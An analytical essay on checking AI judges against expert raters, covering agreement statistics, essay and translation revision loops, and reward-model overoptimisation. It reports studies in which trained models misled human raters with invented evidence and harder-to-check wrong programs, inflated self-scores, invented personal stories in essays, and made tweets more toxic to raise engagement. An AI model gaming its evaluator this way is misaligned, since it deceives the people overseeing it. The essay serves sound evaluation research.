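The two physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study agreed on 75.6% of 911 decisions. About half of the criteria were met, so two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.51.

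The physicians who graded HealthBench agreed slightly more often, about 78% of the time in Borgohain and Mariathas's data. But they marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people marking that share at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of decisions. Kappa is therefore only about 0.38. This is a rough calculation from the overall averages, but it shows why raw agreement percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

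Kappa in this form suits two raters who choose between categories. *Krippendorff's alpha* also works with more raters, missing ratings and numerical scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, it can count ratings of 7 and 8 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 2 and 8.

Medical benchmarks often report *macro-F1* instead. For one label, such as "met", F1 is

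$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the cases in which both raters chose the label, and $FP$ and $FN$ count those in which only one of them did. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. If experts mark 77% of criteria as met, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.44.

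The table compares three studies by macro-F1:

| | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (2025) | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | 0.709 (GPT-4.1) |
| PRBench (2025) | 0.813 | 0.802 (GPT-4.1), 0.801 (o4-mini), 0.765 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| JHealthBench-L (2026) | 0.756 | 0.795 to 0.851 (nine judge set-ups, against the settled verdicts) |

Borgohain and Mariathas also report that agreement on HealthBench ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reproduced the judge's score, getting 0.707 when it ran GPT-4.1 on a sample of 3,000 HealthBench answers.

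For PRBench, two experts and each AI judge graded GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. Kappa was 0.589 between the experts and averaged 0.603 between o4-mini and the experts. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other, and chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

### Expert agreement as a ceiling

If experts disagree about a quarter of all decisions, a judge cannot agree with every expert on those decisions. A developer can therefore usually expect a judge to agree with an expert at most as often as a second expert does.

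A judge that reaches this ceiling can still make mistakes. Suppose two experts make unrelated mistakes on yes-or-no criteria, each with error rate $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $(1-q)^2 + q^2$. For the 75.6% agreement in Hisada and colleagues' study, $q$ would be about 14%. A judge that never made a mistake would then agree with each expert about 86% of the time, well above the supposed ceiling. A judge that agrees with each expert 76% of the time is about as reliable as a single expert, if its errors are also unrelated to theirs.

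The choice of reference matters for the same reason. Hisada and colleagues compared their judges with the settled verdicts, which are less noisy than one physician's opinion. All nine judge set-ups scored higher against those verdicts than the two physicians scored against each other (0.756). Against the same verdicts, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, and the best judge scored 0.851. This comparison favours the physicians, because when they agreed, their answer usually became the verdict. A third physician who had no part in the verdicts would provide a fairer test.

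Experts' disagreements also tend to be less systematic than a judge's errors, and agreement statistics don't capture this difference. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, and most of the variation depended on the particular case. Such disagreements largely cancel when a study averages many ratings, but a judge's biases don't. So a judge can match the experts' rate of disagreement and still have a bias that a generator can exploit.

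Distortion can still be measured when experts often disagree, because random disagreement makes their average less precise without pushing it up or down. Some disagreement is also avoidable. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, where the medicine was uncertain but the question was clear. This suggests giving raters the full background of a task before paying for more raters, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

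### Checking the judge before optimisation

The judge should score the same unoptimised outputs as the experts. A developer should compare the two sets of scores using more than one statistic, because a judge can rank outputs exactly as the experts do and still score all of them too high. Suppose experts give four essays 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. The correlation is 1, the highest possible value, but the *mean offset*, the average amount by which the judge's scores exceed the experts', is 2.

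Li and colleagues recommend a form of the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) that measures whether two raters give the same scores, not just the same ranking. For the four essays, it is 0.45. The ICC doesn't show whether the judge is too generous or too harsh, so the report should state the offset separately.

A judge's average offset from human scores can be positive or negative. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored answers higher than a human expert did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which AI judges scored essays lower than people did. In the Arabic study, the judge Grok 4.3 had only a small offset because its errors above and below the expert's scores mostly cancelled out.

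A straight line can separate a general offset from a stretched or compressed scale. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicts the human rating $H$ from the judge's score $J$:

$$H = \alpha + \beta J.$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the judge uses the scale as people do, and $\alpha$ corrects a constant offset. $\beta$ falls below 1 if the judge exaggerates differences and rises above 1 if it compresses them, for example by giving scores from 4 to 7 to work that deserves 2 to 9. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* reverses these two cases, which doesn't fit its formula. Random errors in the judge's scores also lower $\beta$, so a low value doesn't prove that the judge exaggerates.

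*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies finding that AI judges commonly compress their ratings, avoiding the ends of the scale. Compressed scores reflect only part of a real improvement, which lowers the measured distortion and can hide exploitation.

### False positives and false negatives for each criterion

The average difference between a judge's scores and human scores can hide larger errors on single criteria. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded its own reports, and its scores averaged 0.05 below the human ones. It gave 0.75 for explaining the limitations of the data, where people gave 0.94, and 0.89 for putting p-values in context, where people gave 0.84. A generator trained against this judge could gain undeserved credit for how it presents p-values, even though the judge is too strict overall.

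For yes-or-no criteria, the developer should therefore count false negatives and false positives separately for each criterion. In an invented example, experts decide that 40 of 100 answers meet a criterion, and the judge accepts 34 of those 40 and 15 of the other 60. Its false-negative rate is 6/40, or 15%, and its false-positive rate is 15/60, or 25%. It accepts 49 answers in total, compared with the experts' 40, so its offset is +9 percentage points.

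Now suppose that the generator improves without exploiting the judge until 80 of 100 answers meet the criterion, while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge accepts 68 of the 80 good answers and 5 of the 20 bad ones, 73 in total, so its offset is −7 points and the distortion is −16 points. If the generator had also learned to fool the judge, this distortion could have hidden the effect. A developer who knows both error rates from the start can calculate what the gap should be after an honest improvement and compare it with the gap that the experts find.

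The sample needs enough bad outputs to estimate the judge's false-positive rate. If 95 of 100 answers meet a criterion, the estimate depends on only five answers and is very imprecise. Adding weak outputs on purpose helps, but the judge's overall offset from the experts should then be calculated from the ordinary outputs only.

Running the judge twice on the same material is also useful, because a developer who doesn't know how often its verdicts change could mistake its inconsistency for an effect of optimisation. When Hisada and colleagues had their judge regrade the same answers against the same criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

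Judges that perform equally well on one statistic can differ on another. Two of the judges that Hisada and colleagues tested had nearly the same macro-F1, 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.847 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but their scores for whole answers differed from the physicians' by an average of 0.144 and 0.197, respectively. Errors on heavily weighted criteria, or errors in the same direction, change an answer's score more than small, scattered errors.

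### Agreement depends on the task

Checking a judge on one kind of work gives little evidence of how well it does on another. The figures below are for GPT-4o, the strongest judge overall in JUDGE-BENCH. The human figure is how closely a single rater typically agrees with the combined ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues could calculate it only for some datasets.

| Task | Statistic | GPT-4o | Human raters |
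|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of medical answers | kappa | 0.01 | – |
| Quality of recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation, 2020 data | correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translation, 2023 data | correlation | 0.22 | – |

The models date from 2024, so current judges may do better, and part of the poor result on safety came from models that refused to answer or explained instead of rating. But results for the same task differed greatly between two datasets. Every model also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a problem for anyone who uses a judge to improve machine-written text.

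JUDGE-BENCH also contains a version of the instruction-following test with answers designed to mislead evaluators, which is closer to what optimisation does. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on ordinary answers to 0.58 on the misleading ones, and that of a weaker model, Mixtral-8x7B, fell from 0.54 to 0.06. Good agreement on ordinary answers therefore doesn't mean that a judge is hard to exploit.

### Agreement depends on the scale

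Li and colleagues tested whether the range of the grading scale affects agreement between human and model raters. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could give fractional scores, so the scales differed only in their numerical range. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100.

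These differences are modest, and the best scale varied by benchmark. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 did best. The students were also not experts in any particular field. The study is therefore only weak evidence for preferring 0–5. It does give good reason to have the experts and the judge use the same scale, and to keep that scale fixed between two stages of a comparison.

Agreement varied much more between tasks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, it reached 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, but only 0.582 for the quality of summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench. Averaging across all tasks hid these differences. The average error hid them too, because it was smaller on MT-Bench (8.5% of the scale) than on sentence similarity (10.2%). If most answers deserve similar scores, a judge can stay close to the human average without being able to tell a good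 answer from a slightly worse one.

### When the experts are misled too

So far, the experts' average has stood for true quality. But an output that fools the judge may fool the experts as well. If the experts' rating $H_t$ is the true quality $Q_t$ plus an error $E_t$, the measured distortion is

$$(J_t - J_0) - (Q_t - Q_0) - (E_t - E_0).$$

If optimisation makes the experts overrate the outputs more than before, the last bracket is positive and the measured distortion is too small. In the worst case, optimisation misleads the judge and the experts equally, and the measured distortion is zero.

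Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary training can have this effect on people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) with rewards meant to resemble human judgment. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's ratings of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

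The raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, for the questions, and 10 students with experience in Python for the programs. They judged outputs for 250 questions or problems per task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. Training made them accept more outputs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The raters' false-positive rate, measured on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose in all three set-ups:

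| | More outputs accepted | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters were still putting in as much effort. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But after training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the tests that raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

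These results show that the problem is real, but the size of the effect may differ in a study with qualified experts. The raters had three minutes to read texts of about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in that time, so they often couldn't check the evidence. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill. Their rewards also imitated human judgment, including its weaknesses. An AI judge with a rubric may have different weaknesses, and tricks that exploit those may not work on people. But if a judge and its human raters share a bias, they will agree because of it, as Bavaresco and colleagues warn, and this will raise the judge's score on an agreement check.

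The most obvious remedy is to give experts more time. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the correct answers to the questions, so careful readers could find them. A developer should let experts take as long as they would at work and record how long they take. Asking experts how confident they feel is not a substitute, because training increased the number of wrong answers to the questions that raters accepted with full confidence.

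Experts also need **reference material**, such as the source documents, a model answer or a list of checked facts, so they can compare a claim with its source instead of judging whether it sounds right. Someone who has not seen the outputs should provide this material. To test whether experts have enough time and reference material, the developer can insert known errors into some outputs and count how many the experts miss. Experts probably miss a larger share of the errors that survived optimisation, since these are likely to be harder to spot than inserted ones.

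Finally, experts should give **an overall rating without the rubric**. A rubric directs attention to what its writers expected, and Hisada and colleagues cite evidence that rubric grading can miss errors nobody anticipated. A simple question, such as how useful the answer would be to the person who asked, lets experts penalise invented sources or padding that no criterion mentions. Experts should answer this question before they see the criteria, or a separate group should answer it, because people who have just graded against the criteria will find it hard to ignore them.

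## The essay experiment: one rubric, one judge, human raters

In the essay study by Pan and colleagues, an AI judge and human raters scored the same drafts by the same written criteria while a model revised them. Another copy of the judge scored every draft without seeing the earlier ones. Comparing the three sets of scores gives some idea of where the judge's extra points came from.

### How the loop worked

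The experiment started with 23 personal essays for college applications, collected in 2019, before students could easily get help from a language model. The rubric had four items, each scored from 1 to 10: Style, Depth/Reflection, Details/Development, and Conventions, which covers grammar, punctuation and editing. The rubric described what an essay needed for each range of scores. Under Details, for example, an essay that only listed details or generalized was supposed to score 4 to 6, and a 9 or 10 required vivid detail and metaphoric language. Each essay also received an overall score.

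Pan and colleagues used the same model as generator and judge, with different instructions for each role. They ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. Each trajectory consisted of the original essay and five successive revisions.

The experiment also varied how much of the conversation each role could see. The judge and the generator each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, each model produced 92 trajectories.

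The raters were 23 freelancers, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. They first took part in a trial round with essays of known quality, some by professional essayists and some by middle-school pupils. Three raters scored each essay in the study, and no rater saw two versions from the same trajectory.

That last precaution was weaker than it sounds, because each original essay led to eight trajectories, four per model. If the same team rated everything, it had 943 essays to score (23 originals and 920 revisions). At three ratings per essay, the average rater scored about 123 essays, or roughly five versions of each of the 23 stories. Shuffling the essays should have kept this from favouring early or late drafts, but raters probably recognised many of the stories.

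### What happened to the scores

GPT-3.5 and the raters gave the original essays similar scores, so almost all of the gap between their scores arose during revision. The raters' scores fell in the last round, by which time GPT-3.5's scores had levelled off well above them.

The judge and the human raters continued to agree only on Conventions, where both sets of scores kept rising. On the other three rubric items, the raters saw no further improvement after the first revision, or thought that the essays got worse in the last few rounds. Grammar has fairly definite rules, so a model can correct a mistake without needing to predict what a reader will enjoy. A developer who had checked the judge only on Conventions would have concluded that it was reliable.

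GPT-4 also scored its own revisions higher than the raters did. The raters' scores lagged behind in the middle rounds but rose again towards the end. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may be less prone to reward hacking.

The amount of visible history had a less obvious effect. For GPT-3.5, the gap between judge and raters was clear when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. The gap was not statistically significant when one role saw more rounds than the other. The total amount of history can't explain this pattern, because the gap was clear when each role saw one round but not when one role saw one and the other saw three.

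But a large gap can still be statistically insignificant, especially with 23 essays per setting. If one setting has a gap of 0.9 points and another has a gap of 0.7, each with a margin of error of 0.8, only the first is statistically significant, although the two are almost equal. To show that shared history matters, a study has to test the difference between the settings directly.

### Two of the conversations

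The appendix of the essay study contains one full conversation for each model. In the GPT-3.5 conversation, a student's essay describes leading a choral speaking team whose members don't come to practice. The judge gave the original essay a 5 for Details and complained that it lacked vivid sensory description. The generator then rephrased the essay almost sentence by sentence and added hardly any new detail. In the next round, the judge praised the "vivid sensory descriptions" and gave Details an 8.

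From then on, the middle of the essay didn't change. The generator replaced a few words in the opening and added more and more sentences at the end about what the experience had taught the student. It also deleted the original's last line, a joking aside that the team had finished in the top three. The judge scored the original 6 for Depth and the final version 8, though a human reader might have preferred the ending with the joke.

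The second and third revisions in this conversation are identical, although the prompt told the generator not to copy its essay. The judge gave the text 9 for Depth and 9 for Details the first time, but 8 and 7 the second time. One pair of scores is weak evidence, because the settings made the model's answers vary at random. It would be useful to resubmit unchanged essays on purpose and see how their scores change.

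In the GPT-4 conversation, the essay starts as general advice on happiness, with no personal story. The judge's feedback called for personal examples, so the generator invented a lonely term at college and, later, a cheerful friend called Lisa who works as a lawyer. The feedback on both was positive. By the third revision, the judge's scores had reached the maximum on every item.

In a real college application, an invented life story would be a serious fault. But the rubric had no item for truthfulness, and raters who saw only one version of a trajectory couldn't tell that the stories weren't in the original. Some of the recovery in the raters' scores for GPT-4 may therefore reflect invented material.

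*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a paper from the same year by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues, covers damage that the main score doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues describe a model that repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated people, and the tweets became more toxic. The tweets may also have become more engaging. In that case, a judge and a panel of experts who both rated engagement could agree perfectly, and the gap between them would be zero even though the tweets had become more harmful. This is another reason to collect an overall rating without the rubric, or to rate the side effect separately.

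### The same judge outside the conversation

The *online judge* sees earlier drafts and its own earlier comments, and its advice shapes the next draft. The *offline judge* is the same model with the same rubric, but it scores one essay at a time and has no influence on later drafts. This puts it in much the same position as the human raters.

With both sets of scores, a developer can split the gap into two parts. If $J^{\text{on}}_t$ and $J^{\text{off}}_t$ are the average online and offline scores at round $t$, and $H_t$ is the raters' average, then

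$$J^{\text{on}}_t - H_t = (J^{\text{on}}_t - J^{\text{off}}_t) + (J^{\text{off}}_t - H_t).$$

The first part is how much the conversation changes the judge's score. The second is how much the model overrates the essay when the essay is its only input.

In the earlier invented example, the older model ended with 8.2 from the judge and 5.8 from the experts. If the offline judge gave the same final drafts 6.1, then 2.1 points of the 2.4-point gap would come from the conversation and 0.3 from the text. If it gave them 8.0, only 0.2 would come from the conversation and 2.2 from the text, so the model would be overrating the text itself.

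The distortion splits in the same way. A first draft has no history, so the online and offline judges should give it the same score on average. In the example, that score was 6.0. The experts gave the first drafts 6.1, so the second part started at 6.0 − 6.1 = −0.1 and grew by 0.4. The distortion of 2.5 is therefore 2.1 from the first part plus 0.4 from the second.

In the essay study, the offline scores for GPT-3.5 stayed close to the raters' scores, so most of the gap was in the first part. Pan and colleagues discuss the offline result only for GPT-3.5. They conclude that an AI judge alone was not enough to produce the divergence and that repeated revision was essential.

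If most of the gap comes from the conversation, the developer can easily get a more accurate final score by scoring the last draft again in a fresh conversation. Rescoring doesn't undo any harm the judge's advice did to the essay. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a language model revised its answers on the advice of a judge that lacked important information. According to automatic checkers, the answers got worse in each of three rounds, even though the judge started afresh every time.

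### Do the generator and the judge share a blind spot?

Pan and colleagues suggest that the generator and the judge take the same shortcuts because they are the same model. The generator makes a change that only seems to improve the essay, the judge wrongly scores it as an improvement, and the essay drifts towards a version that both overrate.

When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays offline, its scores stayed near the human raters'. This suggests that the inflation came more from the conversation than from the text, because if the text alone were the cause, the same model should have inflated its offline scores too.

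One weakness in this argument is that the offline judge may have given every essay a similar score. The raters' averages didn't move far, so such a judge's scores could have stayed close to them without tracking changes in essay quality. Having the offline judge score the essays of known quality from the raters' trial round would test this. If it scored the professional essays much higher than the middle-school ones, its agreement with the raters would be stronger evidence.

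The results on shared history also make it hard to attribute the gap only to the judge's access to the conversation. The judge's context included three earlier rounds in two of the settings, but the gap was clear only when the generator's context also included three rounds. If that difference is real, the earlier rounds in the generator's context must have changed the essays in some way that affected the judge's scores.

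A modified version of the explanation would fit all of these results. As the two roles talk, they may come to share a misreading of the rubric, for example that "depth" means a longer closing paragraph about lessons learned. A judge that has asked for such a paragraph gives credit when it appears, but a copy that reads only the finished essay may not.

A conversation could raise scores in simpler ways. A judge may rate each revision above the last by default, or it may score consistently with praise it has already given. *Who Flips?* (2026) supports the second possibility. Seven models changed their answers in response to an argument more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself than when the argument was anonymous, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical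 outputs attributed to other models.

History can lower scores too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained no history, some described the text as a revision, and some also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the full history than with none. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell the most, by 0.71 points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41. In a test on a single summary, GPT-4.1's scores fell just as much when the prompt included an instruction to disregard the history.

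In an essay loop, a low first score could therefore keep later scores down, the opposite of inflation. But Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test the effect of high earlier scores. In the later rounds of the GPT-3.5 conversation, the judge's history was full of eights and nines, which may have raised its scores.

An AI judge may also score a revision higher just because it is a revision, which is hard to distinguish from real improvement. *MaRGen* (2025) describes a system where one model writes market research reports and another reviews them. The reviewer's scores rose every round, and the researchers suspected a bias toward later versions. They then had a model compare versions of 20 reports without being told which came first, and it still preferred the later ones. The text itself must have contributed to the higher scores, but a blind comparison by another AI judge can't show that experts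 would agree.

### Inflation without a shared history

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found large inflation in a loop that showed the model only the latest output or the latest feedback. They tested six models on translation, on writing text that contained a list of required words, and on mathematics. Each model judged and revised its own work for up to ten rounds. They call the gap, the amount by which a model overrates its own output, "self-bias".

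For translations into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, the score started at 0 and lost one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. An automatic comparison with reference translations usually took the place of human raters. As a check, one graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth, for each of three models:

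| | Human score | Model's own score | Gap | Distortion | Possible rise in own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.1 → 14.6 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 8.4 → 17.6 | 9.2 | 8.9 |

The gaps and distortions here are calculated from the average scores. Xu and colleagues report a starting gap of 9.62 for Gemini, which doesn't match their own averages.

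After ten rounds, all three models scored their own translations as almost free of errors, but the human scores had barely moved or had fallen. In one example, a researcher says that some mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. Two revisions later, the translation used "non-diabetic" and had "he elaborated" instead of "he added", but the rats had still developed diabetes. The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0.

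The distortions mostly reflect where each model's scores began, since the last two columns of the table are so similar. This helps explain why GPT-4's distortion was almost three times GPT-3.5's, which seems to contradict the essay study. GPT-3.5 had rated its first translations so highly that its score could rise by only 2.6 points, and it rose by nearly that much. GPT-4's score could rise more than twice as far, and it also rose nearly to the maximum. Although GPT-3.5 had the smallest distortion, it was the least accurate judge of its own work at both stages, with the largest gap.

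The missing history doesn't prove that the text alone misled the models. In this loop, a revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. Like best-of-n sampling, this rule favours versions that the model happened to score too high. Scoring the final translations again would show how much of the inflation was due to chance. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, every new draft replaced the old one, whatever its score.

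Another experiment by Xu and colleagues gives better evidence that models can overrate text in their own style. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased translations that a different system had written, without trying to improve them. The paraphrases scored worse on the automatic comparison, but the models rated them as improvements. A long conversation or repeated revision can't explain this, because the experiment involved neither.

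The models were capable of better translations. All three models' translations improved over the rounds when a tool with access to the reference translation marked the errors and their severity, without supplying corrections. With this feedback, GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice, and its human score rose from −11 to −1. In this case at least, the earlier error persisted for lack of accurate feedback.

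Zhou found something similar with school mathematics. When the judge had to give its own answer first, its false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. The judge could recognise the wrong answers, but it accepted them when it only had to decide whether they looked right.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The essay study and the translation study used different tasks and different loops, so neither shows whether the conversation or the text inflates scores more. A better experiment would take saved drafts that human raters have already scored and have the same model score each one several times with different conversation histories, much as Kapetanovic and colleagues did with their fixed texts.

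| What the judge receives | If the conversation inflates scores | If the text inflates scores |
|---|---|---|
| The final draft without history | The score falls towards the raters' score | The score stays high |
| The original essay, described as a fifth revision | The score rises | The score doesn't change |
| An unchanged draft, resubmitted after more feedback | The score rises | The score doesn't change |
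| The final draft with its history, but without earlier scores and praise | The score falls | The score stays high |

These results could be mixed, since both causes may be present. If the second test has no effect but the third raises scores, the judge is probably responding to its own feedback and not to the word "revision".

To test for a shared misreading, the researchers would run two separate conversations about the same original essay and swap their histories before the final scoring. If the judge scores a draft higher with the history that produced it than with the other history, the match between text and conversation matters. Scores from a different company's model, again without history, would help show whether a blind spot is specific to one model or common to AI judges.

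Some human raters should also read the whole conversation. The online judge in the essay study had the weak first draft in its context, but the raters never saw that draft. A teacher who has watched a student improve may mark the last draft more generously than a stranger would. If raters who read the whole conversation also gave higher scores, part of the judge's inflation would be an ordinary effect of seeing the earlier work.

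### Other limits of the essay study

The experiment used two models from 2023, which are now far behind the best ones. GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as both generator and judge, so its smaller gap could come from better essays, more accurate judging, or both.

The experiment also had no control group of essays that a model revised without the judge's advice. The generator had to change the essay in every round, and the judge had to suggest improvements even if the essay was already good. Five forced rewrites might damage an essay whatever the advice was, so the pursuit of a higher score may not explain why the raters' scores fell at the last revision.

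The first revision responded to feedback, but it also turned a human-written essay into a model-written one. Bavaresco and colleagues found that AI judges agree less with people about machine-written text than about human-written text, so part of the gap may have appeared as soon as the model rewrote the essay. Measuring the change from the first revision to the fifth would avoid this problem.

The judge and the raters may not have used exactly the same criteria either. In both published conversations, the judge gave a score for "Originality", which isn't one of the four items in the published rubric. The judge's instructions also set a scale of 0 to 10, while the rubric's scale started at 1. These differences are too small to explain the opposite trends for GPT-3.5, but they would matter when interpreting a gap of a few tenths of a point.

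### Revision loops with newer models

No known study has repeated the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer revision studies often rely on automatic scores. *FeedEval* (2026) used a trained scoring model to measure how much student essays improved after revision. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave research papers higher scores after revisions based on AI reviews, by an average of 0.30 points for AI-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones.

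*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) combined different models as writers and graders. The average grade rose from 59% to 76% over three rounds, with most of the increase coming after the first round of feedback. The raters in the essay study also saw most of the improvement in the first revision. A developer who suspects that later rounds mainly inflate the grades could therefore start by asking experts to compare the first revision with the last.

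The closest recent study, *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.6 Sol write patent applications and revise them for four rounds on an AI judge's advice. The judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities. It worked from the current draft alone, which leaves little room for the conversation to inflate the scores. The researchers averaged five separate evaluations, which removes most of the random error.

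This study also included the comparison that was missing from the essay experiment. In a second group, the model revised its drafts without seeing the judge's report. The judge's average scores for nine inventions were as follows:

| | First draft | After four rounds, without advice | After four rounds, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast setting with little reasoning | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Slow setting with extensive reasoning | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

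About 70% of the increase in the fast setting and half of the increase in the slow one also occurred without the judge's advice. The advice added about 0.4 points in each setting. Without the second group, the whole improvement would have appeared to come from the judge.

A patent attorney scored 22 drafts on the same five qualities, and the AI judge's scores were 1.85 points higher on average. This gap is larger than the whole increase over four rounds in either setting. Their overall scores correlated at 0.72, so the judge and the attorney broadly agreed about which drafts were better.

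The agreement was uneven, though, with a correlation of 0.83 for figure quality but only 0.10 for the strength of the patent claims, which define what the patent would protect. The judge's average score for claims was within 0.06 points of the attorney's, but a judge that hardly distinguishes strong claims from weak ones gives a generator little guidance on how to improve them.

The attorney's comparison pools drafts from different conditions, so it shows a gap between the judge's scores and the attorney's, but not whether revision widened that gap. The judge may have overrated the first drafts by 1.85 points as well, in which case the revisions improved the drafts as much as its scores suggested. Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that a higher score from the judge doesn't establish that a professional would see an improvement. To find out, attorneys would have to score the first and last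 drafts from the guided revisions in both settings. That is 36 drafts, only 14 more than the attorney has already scored, and two attorneys could divide them so that neither sees both versions of the same application.

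## Checking a training run when experts cannot rate everything

Two attorneys could rate 36 patent drafts in a few days, but a training run produces far more outputs than that. In each of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge graded about a million answers. Even rating a sample from each saved checkpoint is expensive, because a developer needs ratings from many points in the run to tell when quality stopped improving.

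The usual substitute for expert ratings is a *stand-in gold judge*, which is a stronger model or a panel of models. A cheaper *training judge* provides the reward. The stand-in scores a small sample of outputs at regular intervals and has no influence on training. If the training judge's scores keep rising after the stand-in's scores start to fall, the developer concludes that the generator is exploiting the training judge. This conclusion depends on the stand-in being harder to fool than the training judge.

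### A gold standard made from another model

Gao and colleagues used this design in 2022 to study reward models, which are trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. They needed too many measurements to pay people for all of them, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against one of the smaller models and recorded the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

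The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for the gold score under each form of optimisation. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised generator, and let $R$ be the change in the gold score since the start. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

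The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and must be fitted to data. A large $\alpha$ means the gold score rises quickly at first, and a large $\beta$ means over-optimisation soon lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of samples and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples, where it is 1 point higher than at the start. With 60,000 samples, 400 times as many, $d$ is about 3.2 and the improvement is only 0.66 points.

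Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so a generator could optimise against them for longer before the gold score fell. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. Penalising the generator for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score it reached at a given distance from that behaviour. This distance is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which moves the generator much further for the same improvement.

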